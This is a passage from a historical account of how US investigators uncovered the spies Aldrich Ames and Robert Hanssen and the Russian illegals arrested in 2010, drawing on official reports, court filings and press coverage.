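Money helped investigators expose Aldrich Ames, an officer in the CIA division that ran operations against the Soviet Union, although it had not led them to John Walker. The first lead in the Ames case, however, was the loss of the CIA's Soviet sources. In autumn 1985 the agency began to learn that the KGB was arresting them. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *An Assessment of the Aldrich H. Ames Espionage Case and Its Implications* (1994), the Soviets uncovered more than 20 operations in 1985 and 1986 and executed ten of the sources.

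Ames had betrayed most of these people, though Robert Hanssen had also named some of them. Ames headed the branch that checked whether the CIA's Soviet operations were secure, so he knew about nearly all of them. He was also in debt and facing a costly divorce. On 16 April 1985 he walked into the Soviet embassy in Washington and left a note asking for $50,000. He had a good excuse to be there, because the CIA and the FBI had approved his meeting Soviet officials to assess them as possible sources. One of these officials, a diplomat named Sergey Chuvakhin, gave him the cash on 17 May. On 13 June Ames gave Chuvakhin documents that identified more than ten of the most important CIA and FBI sources. He later said he did this partly to protect himself, since these were the people best placed to tell the CIA about him.

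### Explanations other than a mole

At first the CIA had good reason to blame Edward Lee Howard for the loss of its sources. It had trained him for a post in Moscow and then dismissed him in 1983, and he had sold what he knew to the KGB. Vitaly Yurchenko, a KGB defector, gave the CIA the clue that led to Howard in August 1985, and Howard fled the country in September. But Howard had never known about three valuable sources whom the KGB arrested that year.

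The CIA Inspector General describes three theories about the remaining losses: each source or his CIA officers had made a fatal mistake, the KGB had got into the CIA's Moscow station or its communications, or there was a mole. The CIA tested its communications in late 1985, but the KGB did not visibly react. In 1987 investigators spent months on a report that a Marine guard had let the KGB into the Moscow embassy, and eventually decided it was false.

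The speed of the arrests also seemed to be evidence that there was no mole. CIA spy hunters assumed that a service with a valuable source would not endanger him by immediately arresting everyone he named. Ames says his handlers told him they regretted the arrests, but that their political leaders had left them little choice. The KGB then tried to protect Ames with false explanations. It spread word among its own staff that Howard was to blame, and made one source it had already arrested contact someone in the United States as if he were free. In June 1988 it had an officer tell the CIA that poor practice had ruined five of the cases. The CIA spent much of the next two years working out whether to believe him.

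A four-person CIA team had been studying the losses since October 1986. By July 1988 it had concluded that the KGB had caught 16 recruited sources. Howard had certainly known about three of them and might have known about seven more, which left six that he could not have betrayed. The team still did not draw up a formal list of everyone who had known about the lost cases.

### A house without a mortgage

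Ames worked in Rome from 1986 to 1989. His colleagues talked about his spending, and one knew that he and his wife, Rosario, had telephone bills of $5,000 a month. The local security officer raised the matter with the senior CIA officer in Rome. But Ames had let people believe that Rosario came from a rich Colombian family, and nobody recorded the concern in his file.

On 1 August 1989, soon after returning to Washington, Ames paid $540,000 in cash for a house in Arlington, Virginia. He earned less than $70,000 a year. That November a colleague told the CIA's Counterintelligence Center that he seemed to be living beyond his means. The colleague knew that Ames had little money before he went to Rome, that he had had access to the lost cases, and that Rosario's family was not wealthy.

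The centre gave the report to the one investigator who usually handled such inquiries. He found a public record of the sale but none of a mortgage. He also asked for the reports that American banks must file on large cash transactions. In January 1990 the Treasury sent him three, covering deposits of $13,000 in 1985 and $15,000 in 1986, and an exchange of Italian lire for $22,107 after Ames left Rome.

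The investigator then went on a two-month training course, and nobody took over his work. When he came back, his superiors sent him abroad to interview a source about another suspected mole, and then to Europe to study newly opened East German files. In August 1990 a defector described a different mole in the CIA, and the search for that mole lasted more than a year before counterintelligence officials judged the lead unreliable.

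Ames's money could also have had innocent explanations. In a memo of December 1990, the investigator suggested that it might have come from an insurance payment after Ames's mother's death, a loan, or the family of his wife, Rosario. Ames had borrowed $25,000 towards his $49,000 Jaguar, which made the car look less suspicious. In July 1991 a CIA officer in Bogotá reported, on very limited information, that Rosario's family was prominent and had given away land worth several million dollars. The investigator had also recently spent a year on another officer who was living far beyond his salary, and whose money turned out to come from a spouse's inheritance. That probably made a similar story about Ames easier to believe.

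Meanwhile, Ames kept getting posts with access to secrets. In October 1990 he moved into the Counterintelligence Center, where he could read about American double-agent operations. The CIA Inspector General concluded that understaffing of the financial inquiry had delayed his identification by at least two years.

### Two polygraph tests

Ames passed two polygraph tests while he was spying. In the first, on 2 May 1986, he reacted when the examiner asked whether a foreign service had tried to recruit him. He explained that he worked on Soviet operations and worried that the Soviets might approach him in Rome. The examiner repeated the questions and passed him. FBI specialists who studied the charts in June 1993 thought the reaction was still unexplained and also saw signs of deception about disclosing secrets. But by then Ames was the FBI's main suspect, which may have influenced how they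 read the charts.

The second examination began on 12 April 1991. The CIA had just finished interviewing Ames's colleagues, several of whom described spending that his salary could not have covered. One said he would not be surprised if Ames turned out to be a spy, then withdrew the remark. The examiners did not see these interviews. The investigators also wanted the test to look routine, so that Ames would not realise he was a suspect. The examiner therefore asked the standard question about money, which was whether Ames was hiding any financial difficulties. He said no, which by 1991 was probably true.

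Ames reacted to a question about concealing foreign contacts, so the examiner stopped the test and asked him to come back. Four days later, a different examiner passed him. The first examiner wrote in his notes that he did not think Ames was a spy, but that he was not fully convinced because of the money.

In autumn 1991 the CIA put the inquiry into Ames on hold, partly because he had passed the polygraph tests, which falsely reassured investigators, and partly because of the report from Bogotá.

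### Setting the deposits beside the lunches

By then the CIA and the FBI had formed a joint team to look at the losses again. The team first listed the CIA employees who had known about the lost cases. By August 1991 it had 198 names, and it chose 29 of them for closer attention. The FBI members mostly considered who had known what, while the CIA members also relied on their impressions of colleagues. Every member listed Ames as a suspect, but some suspected other people more.

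Sandy Grimes, a CIA member of the team, built a detailed chronology of Ames's activities. She explained in an interview published by the National Security Archive that she entered every meeting with a Soviet or East European official that he had reported as part of his job. Ames had largely stopped reporting his meetings with Chuvakhin in July 1985, but the FBI's Washington field office had records of many more meetings.

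In spring 1992 the team restarted the financial inquiry and used a federal privacy law to request Ames's records from banks and credit card companies. The CIA's security office had not realised in 1990 that it could do this. In June the card companies reported bills of up to $30,000 a month. The bank records arrived in August, and a colleague, Dan Payne, read out the deposits while Grimes typed them into the chronology. Ames had reported a lunch with Chuvakhin on 17 May 1985, and on 18 May he deposited $9,000 in his checking account. The Daily Herald reports that deposits of $5,000 and $8,500 also followed meetings.

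The FBI later matched other deposits to payments from the KGB and, after 1991, its Russian successor. The table lists Grimes's first match and three FBI matches from the Senate report.

| Meeting or payment | Deposits that followed |
|---|---|
| 17 May 1985, lunch with Chuvakhin | $9,000 on 18 May |
| October 1992, meeting in Caracas | 12 deposits totalling $86,700 |
| 30 May 1993, cash left at a dead drop | About $22,800 between 1 and 7 June |
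| 1 and 2 November 1993, meetings in Bogotá | About $43,200 between 3 and 10 November |

Ames kept most of his cash deposits below $10,000, the level at which banks had to report them to the government. That is why the Treasury had found so little in 1990. But the banks' own records showed the date and amount of every deposit.

These matches were much stronger evidence than the house. A rich family could explain the house, as could smuggling drugs or emeralds from Colombia. But a family's gifts would not keep arriving just after meetings with a Soviet diplomat. The FBI eventually counted more than 14 such meetings between May 1985 and July 1986, or about one a month. A deposit made on a random day would therefore have had roughly a one in 30 chance of falling on the day after a meeting. Three unrelated deposits would all do so about once in 27,000 tries. (This overstates the strength of the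 evidence if Ames also made many deposits that followed no meeting, because then a few matches would be likely by chance.)

In all, the team found cash deposits of more than $500,000 and wire transfers of about $1 million, none of which came from his salary. In October 1992 it learned that most of the transfers came from an account Ames held in Zurich.

Ames was the only one of the 29 whose finances the team examined, apparently because a colleague had already reported his spending. The team therefore did not use financial records to pick him out of the 198 names. Without the colleague's report, it would have had no particular reason to request his bank records.

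### The year before the arrest

By October 1992 the joint team was fairly sure that Ames was the mole, but his deposits and lunches did not prove that he had handed over secrets. The FBI took over in 1993 and got permission from the special surveillance court to listen in on his office and home. On 25 June it searched his office and found 144 classified documents, most of them unrelated to his job. On 15 September it searched his household rubbish and found a torn note about a meeting in Bogotá. Officials told the CIA Inspector General that they were not certain until then. In October the FBI searched his house and found computer files that described his payments and the mailbox he marked with chalk to signal his handlers.

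Telephone taps recorded Rosario discussing her husband's trips with him and worrying that border officials would find the cash. She had known about his spying since 1991 or 1992, depending on the account, but unlike Barbara Walker, she did not report him. An FBI officer testified that she had often deposited cash for him, according to the Los Angeles Times (1994).

The FBI hoped to catch Ames with a handler but never did. It arrested him on 21 February 1994 because the CIA was due to send him to a conference in Moscow, and cancelling the trip might have alerted him. He pleaded guilty in April and received a life sentence. Rosario later received 63 months.

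Ames had spent at least $1,397,300 since April 1985, more than four times his take-home pay over the same period. (Taylor and Snow give the $1,397,300 as his earnings from spying.) A KGB statement from 1989 showed that the agency had already paid him about $1.8 million, and the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence put the eventual total at about $2.5 million.

The public account may leave out an informant. The Los Angeles Times' *Russian Informant Credited With Unmasking CIA Spy* cites unnamed officials who said information from a former Communist intelligence officer let the FBI focus on Ames in May 1993. The officials said the classified version of the Inspector General's report described this. If they were right, the informant may have strengthened the case considerably, but the joint team had matched the deposits nine months earlier.

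### How few spies are paid like Ames

Fischer, in *Espionage by the Numbers*, gives the payments in 115 cases of Americans who spied between 1945 and 1998:

| Amount received | Cases |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 51 |
| $50 to $1,000 | 14 |
| $1,000 to $10,000 | 16 |
| $10,000 to $100,000 | 22 |
| $100,000 to $1 million | 8 |
| $1 million or more | 4 |

Only 12 of the 115 received $100,000 or more (ten, according to the accompanying text). Seventy per cent received no more than $10,000, which an investigator could hardly distinguish from a tax refund or the sale of a used car. Some were caught too early to earn anything, and others never wanted money. The second group may be growing. Herbig found that money was a motive for 45 per cent of the Americans who began spying in the 1980s and 28 per cent of those who began later.

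Large payments were rare and usually built up over many years, so a search for unexplained affluence is most likely to find spies who have already done great harm. The search can also miss much of the money a spy is still owed. In November 1993 Ames's handlers told him they were holding another $1.9 million for him, and no American bank had any record of it.

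## Robert Hanssen: a file bought from the sponsoring service

The search for moles continued after Aldrich Ames was arrested in 1994, because the FBI had reports of another spy in American intelligence who had done even more damage. That spy was Robert Hanssen, an FBI officer who had spent most of his career working against Soviet intelligence. The FBI found him in late 2000 by buying Moscow's file on him. The file did not contain his name, because Hanssen had never told his handlers who he was.

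### Spying at intervals

Hanssen began spying in November 1979, eight months after he moved to a counterintelligence squad in New York. According to the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Performance* (2003), he delivered a package to a GRU officer at a Soviet trade organisation. He said he worked for the FBI but gave no name. The GRU paid him at least $21,000, and he betrayed a long-standing FBI source inside the GRU. He stopped in spring 1981, after his wife found him in the basement reading a message from the GRU. He said he confessed to a priest, who suggested giving the money to charity.

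In October 1985 he wrote to the KGB, this time as "Ramon Garcia". Within two months he had named Sergey Motorin and Valeriy Martynov, two KGB officers who were spying for the FBI and whom the Soviets later executed. Over the next six years the KGB paid him three diamonds and at least $500,000 in cash for thousands of pages of secrets. He stopped again in December 1991, when the Soviet Union was collapsing and the FBI and CIA were starting a new mole hunt that he knew about.

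Hanssen tried the GRU again in July 1993. He went up to one of its officers in the garage of the block where the man lived, and said he was from the FBI and had once worked for the KGB as Ramon Garcia. The officer refused his package. The Russians apparently took the approach for an American provocation and protested to Washington, and the FBI opened an investigation. Hanssen followed its progress on the FBI's computer system, and it never identified him.

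Hanssen volunteered again in 1999, to the KGB's successor, the SVR. He was short of money, and he had also come across the FBI's search for the mole while browsing the same computer system. The FBI was pursuing a CIA officer. Hanssen learned the man's name within a day and decided to save him by warning the Russians.

The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia's *Affidavit in Support of Criminal Complaint, Arrest Warrant and Search Warrants* cites 27 letters from Hanssen to his handlers but only two telephone conversations. In November 2000 he told his handlers that he would not meet them because a meeting would reveal his identity, and wrote that anonymity had been "my best protection against betrayal by someone like me".

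Hanssen's first disclosures probably helped overcome the KGB's reluctance to rely on an anonymous source. Ames had named Motorin and Martynov four months earlier, so the KGB could check Hanssen's information against a source it already trusted. The affidavit says Hanssen was expressly trying to protect himself when he betrayed three of the sources Ames also betrayed. A KGB officer spying for the FBI might one day have heard something about him.

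He was much less careful about other things. In 1986 he used an FBI telephone line and answering machine to communicate with the KGB. He also put much of the cash the KGB gave him in a savings account in his own name, at a bank one block from FBI headquarters.

### A warning from his brother-in-law

In August 1990 Mark Wauck, Hanssen's brother-in-law and an FBI officer, heard that Bonnie had found $5,000 in cash in her husband's dresser drawer. He reported this and other suspicious details to a supervisor in the FBI's Chicago office. The two men later remembered the conversation very differently, but the Inspector General believed Wauck had said enough to justify some follow-up. The supervisor dismissed his concerns, partly because no rule required him to pass them on. The FBI also had no central place for collecting such reports.

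Five thousand dollars in a drawer is weak evidence, but looking further would have been easy. Hanssen's savings account was in his own name, and he was then in the middle of a year-long relationship with a stripper, whom he gave a Mercedes and jewels. His colleagues saw none of this and knew him as a severe, churchgoing father of six who did not spend lavishly, so a relative was much better placed to notice the money.

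Wauck's warning apparently went no further than its first reader. Barbara Walker's report had also met a sceptical first reader, but a second office received a copy and took it seriously.

### The wrong man

The CIA officer Hanssen wanted to save was Brian Kelley. CBS News' *To Catch A Spy* tells Kelley's story largely through interviews with him and his lawyer. Kelley caught spies for the CIA and had broken the case of Felix Bloch, a State Department official suspected of working for Moscow. Hanssen told the KGB that the FBI was investigating Bloch, the KGB warned Bloch, and the case collapsed.

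Kelley said that only about seven people at the CIA had known about the Bloch investigation, and that the mole hunters had eliminated everyone except him. He also seemed to know more than anyone else about several other betrayed cases. The mole hunters had narrowed a list of people with access, which is the usual method, but their list covered the wrong agency. The FBI was running the Bloch investigation, so its own staff knew about it too.

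The Inspector General thought the FBI's initial choice of Kelley was understandable, but what the FBI did next is harder to defend. It invented a case about a defector as a pretext for giving Kelley a polygraph test, which he passed. It then sent a man to his door who pretended to be a Russian officer and offered to get him out of the country. Kelley reported the visit the next morning. According to his lawyer, John Moustakas, the investigators took both the passed test and the report as proof that they were dealing with a brilliant spy. If they would have counted a failed test against him as well, the polygraph could not help them determine whether he was a spy.

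When investigators secretly searched Kelley's house, they found a hand-drawn map of Nottoway Park in Vienna, Virginia, where the FBI had seen Russian officers. The map showed his jogging routes, but they thought it showed his dead drops. The mistake had some basis, because Hanssen and the KGB had exchanged packages in the park 17 times between 1985 and 1989, and Kelley lived a tenth of a mile away. Hanssen had lived less than five minutes' walk from the park when he chose it for the exchanges.

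The investigators had other good clues. In February 1999 they asked one of Kelley's colleagues whether Kelley talked about diamonds or went to strip clubs, both details that fit Hanssen well.

In August 1999 investigators confronted Kelley and threatened him with capital charges. They told his sisters and daughters that he worked for Russia. The CIA suspended him with pay, and he spent about 18 months at home waiting to be arrested. CBS News learned that eight of the roughly 25 investigators believed him. The FBI nevertheless sent the Justice Department a 70-page report that presented Kelley as a major KGB mole and asked whether he could be prosecuted. The report did not mention that several senior FBI managers seriously doubted he was the right man.

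### Why the FBI did not look at itself

David Szady, who ran the investigation, told CBS News that he would not have done anything differently. He said the leads had pointed to the CIA, and whenever his team looked at the FBI, the information led them back to the CIA. He also argued that the FBI could not examine the finances of all its employees just because one of them might be a mole. Hanssen had once hacked into a superior's computer and paid $75,000 for work on his house, but Szady did not think either fact would have shown that Hanssen was a spy.

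He is right about each fact alone. But the FBI already knew there was a mole, believed the mole had betrayed FBI operations, and had some information suggesting that one of its own employees might be responsible. According to the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General, the FBI still did not open even a preliminary inquiry into any FBI employee during this search until it identified Hanssen. It was reluctant to suspect its own employees unless a lead named a particular person. This made the search circular, since investigators usually have to examine a group of people before they can name one of them.

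Thomas Kimmel, a senior FBI officer, had noticed that the Russians asked Earl Pitts, an FBI officer arrested for spying in 1996, for much less about the FBI than he could have told them. Kimmel concluded that they already had someone better placed, much as MI5 had drawn conclusions from the questions Germany stopped asking. Pitts thought so too, and told his questioners they might want to look at Hanssen. When Kimmel raised the possibility of a mole in the FBI in early 1999, he was told that the person in charge was 99.9 per cent sure there wasn't one.

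The Inspector General declined to blame any one person or small group, but criticised managers who doubted the case against Kelley and still deferred to the investigators. The Inspector General also said the FBI had kept the weaknesses of that case from the Justice Department. The squad had convinced itself that it had identified Kelley as its suspect by an objective, scientific process, so it was slow to reconsider.

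Poor record-keeping had hampered the search from the beginning. After learning in late 1986 that the Soviets had arrested Motorin and Martynov, the FBI set up a six-person task force. So many people had seen files they had no need to see that the task force could not work out who in the bureau had known about the two men, so it investigated nobody. In September 1987 it nevertheless reported that there was no evidence of a Soviet spy in the FBI.

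By the late 1990s the FBI had a much better record, because its computer system logged every search. Hanssen had repeatedly searched for his own name, his home address, the term "dead drop" and the name of the park where he signalled to his handlers. He would have found these searches very hard to explain, but the FBI rarely checked the logs, and only after somebody had made an allegation.

### Buying the file

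For most of the 1990s, an FBI group offered current and former Russian intelligence officers $1 million and resettlement in the United States for information about the mole. Guinness World Records' *Highest sum paid for a single piece of intelligence* reports that nobody accepted until Aleksandr Shcherbakov did in 2000. In the late 1980s, he had copied the titles of Ramon Garcia's documents into a notebook. Shortly before he resigned in 1995, he copied the rest of the file and hid it in his mother's garage. His export business failed, and he ended up in debt to gangsters. He wanted more than the standard reward, and after months of bargaining the FBI agreed to pay $7 million. He handed over the file in Moscow on 4 November 2000.

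Guinness gives no sources for this account, which gets another spy's first name wrong. The historian Thomas Boghardt gave the same price, $7 million, in a radio interview included in LAist's *Robert Hanssen a Brief History*. Stein (2018) reported in *Riddle Resolved* that a posthumous book by the espionage writer David Wise had identified the informant. These accounts may all depend on the same few insiders, so the figure is best treated as credible but officially unconfirmed. The affidavit says only that the FBI "has come into possession of" one of the most important items.

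The investigators hoped the file would settle the case against Kelley. It included a roughly two-minute recording of a telephone call on 18 August 1986 between the KGB officer Aleksandr Fefelov and the source the KGB called "B". Someone in the room when the team played it told CBS News that the voice clearly wasn't Kelley's. Some of the team argued that Kelley was too clever to have made the call himself and must have used an intermediary. Then an FBI officer recognised the voice as Hanssen's.

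The other item was a plastic rubbish bag. Hanssen wrapped his packages in two bags, and this was the inner one from a package he had left for the KGB. The FBI's laboratory found two usable fingerprints on it. According to Time's *The FBI Spy*, the laboratory compared them with every set in the FBI's personnel files, and both matched Hanssen's.

The fingerprints were better evidence than the recording. The two FBI analysts who formally identified Hanssen's voice had worked closely with him for at least five years, so they knew it well, but they may also have known whom the FBI suspected. A search through everyone's fingerprints could have matched any employee, or none.

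Once the FBI had a name, it could compare the letters with Hanssen's career. B's first letter to the KGB had a Maryland postmark of 1 October 1985. Hanssen had just moved to New York, but FBI records showed that he was in Washington that day. In May 1990 B wrote that a promotion would mean more travel, and that month Hanssen received a job inspecting field offices. B had also quoted a crude remark by General Patton about the Japanese, and a colleague remembered Hanssen using the same quotation. Very few other FBI officers could have matched all of these details.

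The FBI still wanted to catch him with a package. In January 2001 it gave him a new job at headquarters, where it could watch him more easily. Searchers copied a memory card from his briefcase and found letters to and from the Russians on it. On 12 February the FBI found a package containing $50,000 that the SVR had left for him at a dead drop, photographed the contents and put the package back.

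Hanssen and the SVR had agreed to use another dead drop, near Foxstone Park in Vienna, every 18 February. FBI watchers followed him to the park sign that afternoon, according to a further statement to the U.S. District Court. The FBI's *Robert Philip Hanssen Espionage Case* (2001) says he was leaving a package of classified material when agents arrested him. He was two months from retirement. He pleaded guilty in July 2001, agreed to answer investigators' questions, and received a life sentence the following year. The FBI cleared Kelley, who returned to the CIA and taught other counterintelligence officers about the mistakes in the case.

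If the Guinness date is right, the FBI arrested Hanssen only 15 weeks after it got the file. It had spent years trying to identify him without the file.

### Defectors, sources in place and archives

Other officers have exposed their service's sources by defecting, reporting secretly while still in their posts, or copying its records. Alexander Poteyev, for example, betrayed the Russians the FBI arrested in 2010.

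Ruder found that discreetly shared secrets alerted the US Navy to more than half of its traitors. This is the best available evidence that a service depends heavily on what its partners learn. However, that share includes leads that began with telephone calls, so it does not measure how many spies were exposed by defectors or bought files.

A defector's clues can vary in how much they narrow the search. Vitaly Yurchenko, the defector who exposed Edward Howard in 1985, gave a description of Howard that fitted hardly anyone else. He remembered another source as a red-haired man who had once worked for the National Security Agency, which fitted many people. But the FBI had recorded the man's telephone calls to the Soviet embassy in 1980, and former colleagues recognised the voice of Ronald Pelton. A jury convicted Pelton in 1986.

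Yurchenko went back to the Soviet Union after three months, and some Americans wondered whether Moscow had sent him. He had exposed two real spies, Howard and Pelton, which counted in his favour but did not settle the question. Both had lost their access to secrets, so the KGB could have given them up without losing much. The CIA came to regard him as genuine. The defector's lead that delayed the CIA's search for Ames in 1990 was much less valuable.

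An honest defector can also do harm if he remembers only part of what he saw. Anatoliy Golitsyn, a KGB officer who defected in 1961, told the CIA about a mole whose name began with K. The clue helped end the career of Peter Karlow, an innocent CIA officer, and the government did not compensate him until the 1980s.

A source who is still in his post can report a betrayal almost as soon as it happens. In 1983 Michael Bettaney, an MI5 officer, put secret papers through the letterbox of the KGB's chief in London and offered to supply more. The chief suspected a trap. One of his subordinates, Oleg Gordievsky, who had worked for British intelligence for years, told the British about the offer. Few people had access to the papers, and MI5 soon identified Bettaney. He never established a working relationship with the KGB and received a 23-year sentence in 1984.

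A mole who learns about sources in place has a strong reason to betray them before they can expose him, as Ames and Hanssen both did. The KGB recalled Gordievsky to Moscow in 1985 and interrogated him, and he escaped only because the British smuggled him across the Finnish border.

Archives can reveal many more sources than one officer would normally know, but usually years later. Vasili Mitrokhin, a KGB archivist, secretly made notes from its files until 1984 and brought them to Britain in 1992. The notes identified Melita Norwood, a secretary who had begun passing secrets to the Soviet Union in the 1930s, including papers on atomic research. The public learned her name only in 1999, when she was 87. The notes were in Mitrokhin's handwriting and contained no physical evidence comparable to Hanssen's fingerprints. The government never prosecuted her.

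## The Russian illegals arrested in 2010

An illegal is an intelligence officer who lives abroad under a false identity, with no visible link to his own government. Most officers abroad pose as diplomats, so the host country knows whom to watch, but their diplomatic immunity means it can usually only expel the ones it catches. Nobody has a reason to watch an illegal, but he can go to prison if caught because he has no immunity. *Sealed Complaint* (Ricci, 2010), an FBI officer's sworn statement to a New York court, describes how the SVR trained these officers and gave each a false life story, called a legend. The SVR often sent them abroad in couples, who then had children.

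On Sunday 27 June 2010 the FBI arrested ten people. Eight of them were couples:

- Richard and Cynthia Murphy, of Montclair, New Jersey
- Donald Heathfield and Tracey Foley, who lived near Boston
- Michael Zottoli and Patricia Mills, who had moved from Seattle to Virginia
- Juan Lazaro and Vicky Pelaez, of Yonkers, New York

Pelaez, an American born in Peru, used her own name. So did the other two, Anna Chapman and Mikhail Semenko, who were young Russians. *Sealed Complaint* (Kachhia-Patel, 2010), the statement against them, describes them as illegals with shorter training. An eleventh suspect, known as Christopher Metsos, brought the others money from abroad. Police in Cyprus arrested him two days after the others were arrested, but he disappeared after a court released him on bail.

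In July the ten pleaded guilty, and the United States exchanged them at Vienna airport for four prisoners. According to the Department of Justice's *Ten Russian Agents Plead Guilty and Are to Be Removed*, Russia had jailed the four for alleged contact with Western intelligence.

### The source in Moscow

FBI officers told CBS News in *Russian spies living among us* that they had learned of several sets of Russian spies around 2000. Ricci does not explain how, and the earliest evidence in Ricci's statement is a video of Pelaez taking a bag from a man in a South American park in January 2000. A year later, investigators searched the safe deposit box of Heathfield and Foley, who had lived in the United States only since 1999.

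The FBI could hardly have found the couples so early by chance. One of its officials said nobody who knew them suspected they were Russian spies. The most likely explanation is a source inside the SVR, as in the Hanssen case. Most accounts name Alexander Poteyev, an SVR colonel who reportedly helped run illegals in America. Alaska Native News reports that he fled Russia shortly before the arrests and that a court there convicted him of treason and desertion in his absence. The conviction shows that Russia blamed him, and his flight makes the accusation more believable. Outsiders still can't tell whether he identified the first illegals or only later ones.

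### Getting at the messages

Moscow sent some instructions by shortwave radio, in coded bursts that sounded like Morse. Direction finding had led the Germans to the Brussels transmitter, but it can't locate someone who is only listening. But the FBI had hidden microphones in the Yonkers house, which picked up the clicking of an incoming message at least five times in 2003. In 2006 officers secretly searched the Seattle apartment and found a shortwave receiver and notebooks with columns of apparently random numbers.

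Other messages were hidden in pictures on public websites, a technique called steganography. A digital picture is a list of numbers for the colour of each dot, and a program can change many of them slightly to store a message without any visible effect. The SVR's program also encrypted the text.

The FBI got into this system in July 2005, when it searched the Murphys' apartment while they were on holiday. Officers photographed a piece of paper with "alt", "control", "e" and a string of 27 characters on it, and copied computer disks that seemed blank. After some trial and error, investigators used those keys and characters to open the SVR's program on the copied disks. The couple's hard drive listed websites they had visited, so investigators downloaded ordinary-looking pictures from these and linked sites and ran them through the program. More than 100 of the pictures contained readable text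 files. An FBI officer told CBS News that from then on the bureau read every message between the Murphys and Moscow almost as soon as it was sent.

An officer with a camera found the password written down, so the FBI did not have to break the encryption. The password was 27 random characters long, which is probably why somebody had written it down.

Chapman and Semenko had newer equipment. Chapman's laptop created a wireless network that only one other laptop could join, so the messages never crossed the internet. On about ten Wednesdays between January and June 2010, she sat somewhere in Manhattan, such as a coffee shop or a bookshop, while a Russian official passed or waited nearby.

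Wireless devices broadcast an identifying number called a MAC address, which the FBI could record with a tool that anyone could buy. The same two numbers kept appearing when Chapman and the official were close together. On 7 April the official seemed to notice that the FBI was following him and returned to his office. The tool detected only one of the two numbers that day, which was good evidence that it belonged to Chapman's laptop and the other to the official's. This was traffic analysis again, and it worked only because the investigators already knew whom to follow.

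### Following the cash

Illegals need money, and the SVR avoided bank transfers from Russia. On 16 May 2004 Metsos and a Russian diplomat swapped almost identical orange bags as they passed each other on a staircase at a railway station in Queens, while FBI cameras filmed them. Hours later Metsos met Richard Murphy in a restaurant and gave him $175,000, according to CBS News.

The FBI had put a tracking device on Metsos's rental car, and it showed the car stopping near Wurtsboro, north of New York City. Investigators searched the spot that autumn and noticed a half-buried beer bottle. A few inches down they found $60,000 in a package wrapped in duct tape. They photographed the package, put it back and set up a camera. Two years later the camera filmed Zottoli digging up the package.

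Murphy had meanwhile given Zottoli some of the restaurant money in New York in June 2004. They went to different places on the first day and missed each other, so they had to arrange a second attempt over a telephone the FBI was tapping.

By 2009 the FBI could read the plans in advance. Moscow told Murphy to collect $300,000 from another diplomat at a suburban station, which it described as deserted at weekends and free of surveillance cameras. The FBI filmed the handover. Moscow then congratulated Murphy and reported that its people in New York "didn't notice anything suspicious". That September Murphy passed half the money to Zottoli in Brooklyn.

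Each handover connected people who otherwise had little reason to meet. One payment led the FBI from a diplomat to Metsos, then to the Murphys in New Jersey and a couple in Seattle. In June 2010, the diplomat from the 2004 staircase was seen again, in a car outside a Washington restaurant where Semenko was sitting with his laptop. The FBI may already have had most of the names from its source, but it could use the films in court.

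Lazaro and Pelaez collected their pay in South America. Telephone taps suggested that Lazaro was short of money before a trip there in August 2007. On that trip, investigators filmed him with a Russian official in the same park as in 2000, and within days of his return he paid off nearly $8,000 in local taxes. Ames's deposits had similarly followed his lunches.

### Why the FBI waited

If the FBI had arrested the first couple in 2000 or 2001, it would have learned little about how the SVR ran illegals. By waiting, it learned how the SVR forged documents, which diplomats delivered money, how messages travelled, and what Moscow wanted to know. Before President Obama's visit in 2009, for example, the SVR asked for the American position on arms control, Afghanistan and Iran. It also asked Cynthia Murphy, then a student at Columbia University, for personal details of fellow students who were applying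 to the CIA.

Waiting was safe only if the FBI could stop the illegals before they obtained something important. Donald Heathfield had a master's degree from Harvard's school of government and ran a forecasting business that gave him reasons to meet officials. In December 2004 he reported to Moscow that he had discussed research on nuclear "bunker-buster" warheads with a man at a government research facility. FBI officers told CBS News that they worked hard to keep such relationships from developing, sometimes by arranging for him to meet someone else.

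The FBI could not always have known what he was sending. Ricci says the search that recovered the text of that report took place in July 2006, about 19 months after he wrote it. The FBI had microphones in his house by October 2004 and may have learned of the contact sooner, but it was still taking a considerable risk.

The investigation nearly ended in early 2006, when the FBI heard that Canada might soon arrest a Russian illegal and feared that Moscow would recall the ones in America. Officers and prosecutors worked through the night to prepare charges. Canada made the arrest months later, and Moscow recalled nobody, though Metsos stopped coming to the United States.

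### Why it acted in June 2010

Frank Figliuzzi, the FBI's head of counterintelligence, told The Washington Times (2011) that the bureau ended the case because the spies were "getting very close to their objective". Other officials told the paper that this meant getting near Hillary Clinton, then secretary of state. Cynthia Murphy did financial work for an investor with close ties to the Clintons, according to Northern Public Radio (2011).

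This may have been one reason, but it doesn't explain the date very well. Murphy had told Moscow about a politically connected financier in February 2009, 16 months before the arrests. emptywheel's blog post *Why Roll Up the Russian Spy Network Now* (2010) pointed out that none of the surveillance described in the complaint against the couples was very recent, with the latest from March.

The FBI had prepared the couples' arrests before Chapman met its undercover officer, although some people have suggested that she forced it to act. The complaint against the couples is dated 25 June. On 26 June the officer, posing as a Russian official, gave her a false passport to deliver. She handed it to the police the next day, as RANE's *The Dismantling of a Suspected Russian Intelligence Operation* (2010) notes.

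Poteyev's flight better explains the date of the arrests. If he was the source, the SVR would have realised soon after he vanished that he could have betrayed every illegal he knew about, and it would have called them home. The FBI had to arrest them before that happened or lose them.

### Charges without stolen secrets

Prosecutors charged none of the ten with espionage. They charged all of them with conspiring to break the law that requires anyone acting in the United States for a foreign government to notify the attorney general. They had to show that the accused worked under Moscow's direction, and the messages and filmed handovers were good evidence of that. They also had to show that the accused had not notified anyone, which took only a check of the Justice Department's files. An espionage charge would have required them to show that the illegals had passed on, or tried to obtain,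 national defence information. The FBI said that the illegals never got any classified documents, according to Eurasia Review's *FBI Releases Videos, Photos Of Russian Spying From Operation Ghost Stories*.

Nine of the eleven defendants, all except Chapman and Semenko, also faced a charge of conspiring to launder money. Prosecutors argued that the SVR's payments were the proceeds of the crime of working for Russia without registering. The laundering charge carried up to 20 years in prison and the other charge up to five, according to the Department of Justice's *Ten Alleged Secret Agents Arrested in the United States*. Each of the ten pleaded guilty only to the lesser charge.

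Such charges now make up a larger share of recorded cases. Herbig counts acting as a foreign government's agent as one of five types of espionage. In her data, 95 per cent of the Americans whose espionage began in the 1980s committed the classic type, passing controlled national security information to a foreign government. Among those who began later, the figure was 78 per cent.

### A failure or a long investment

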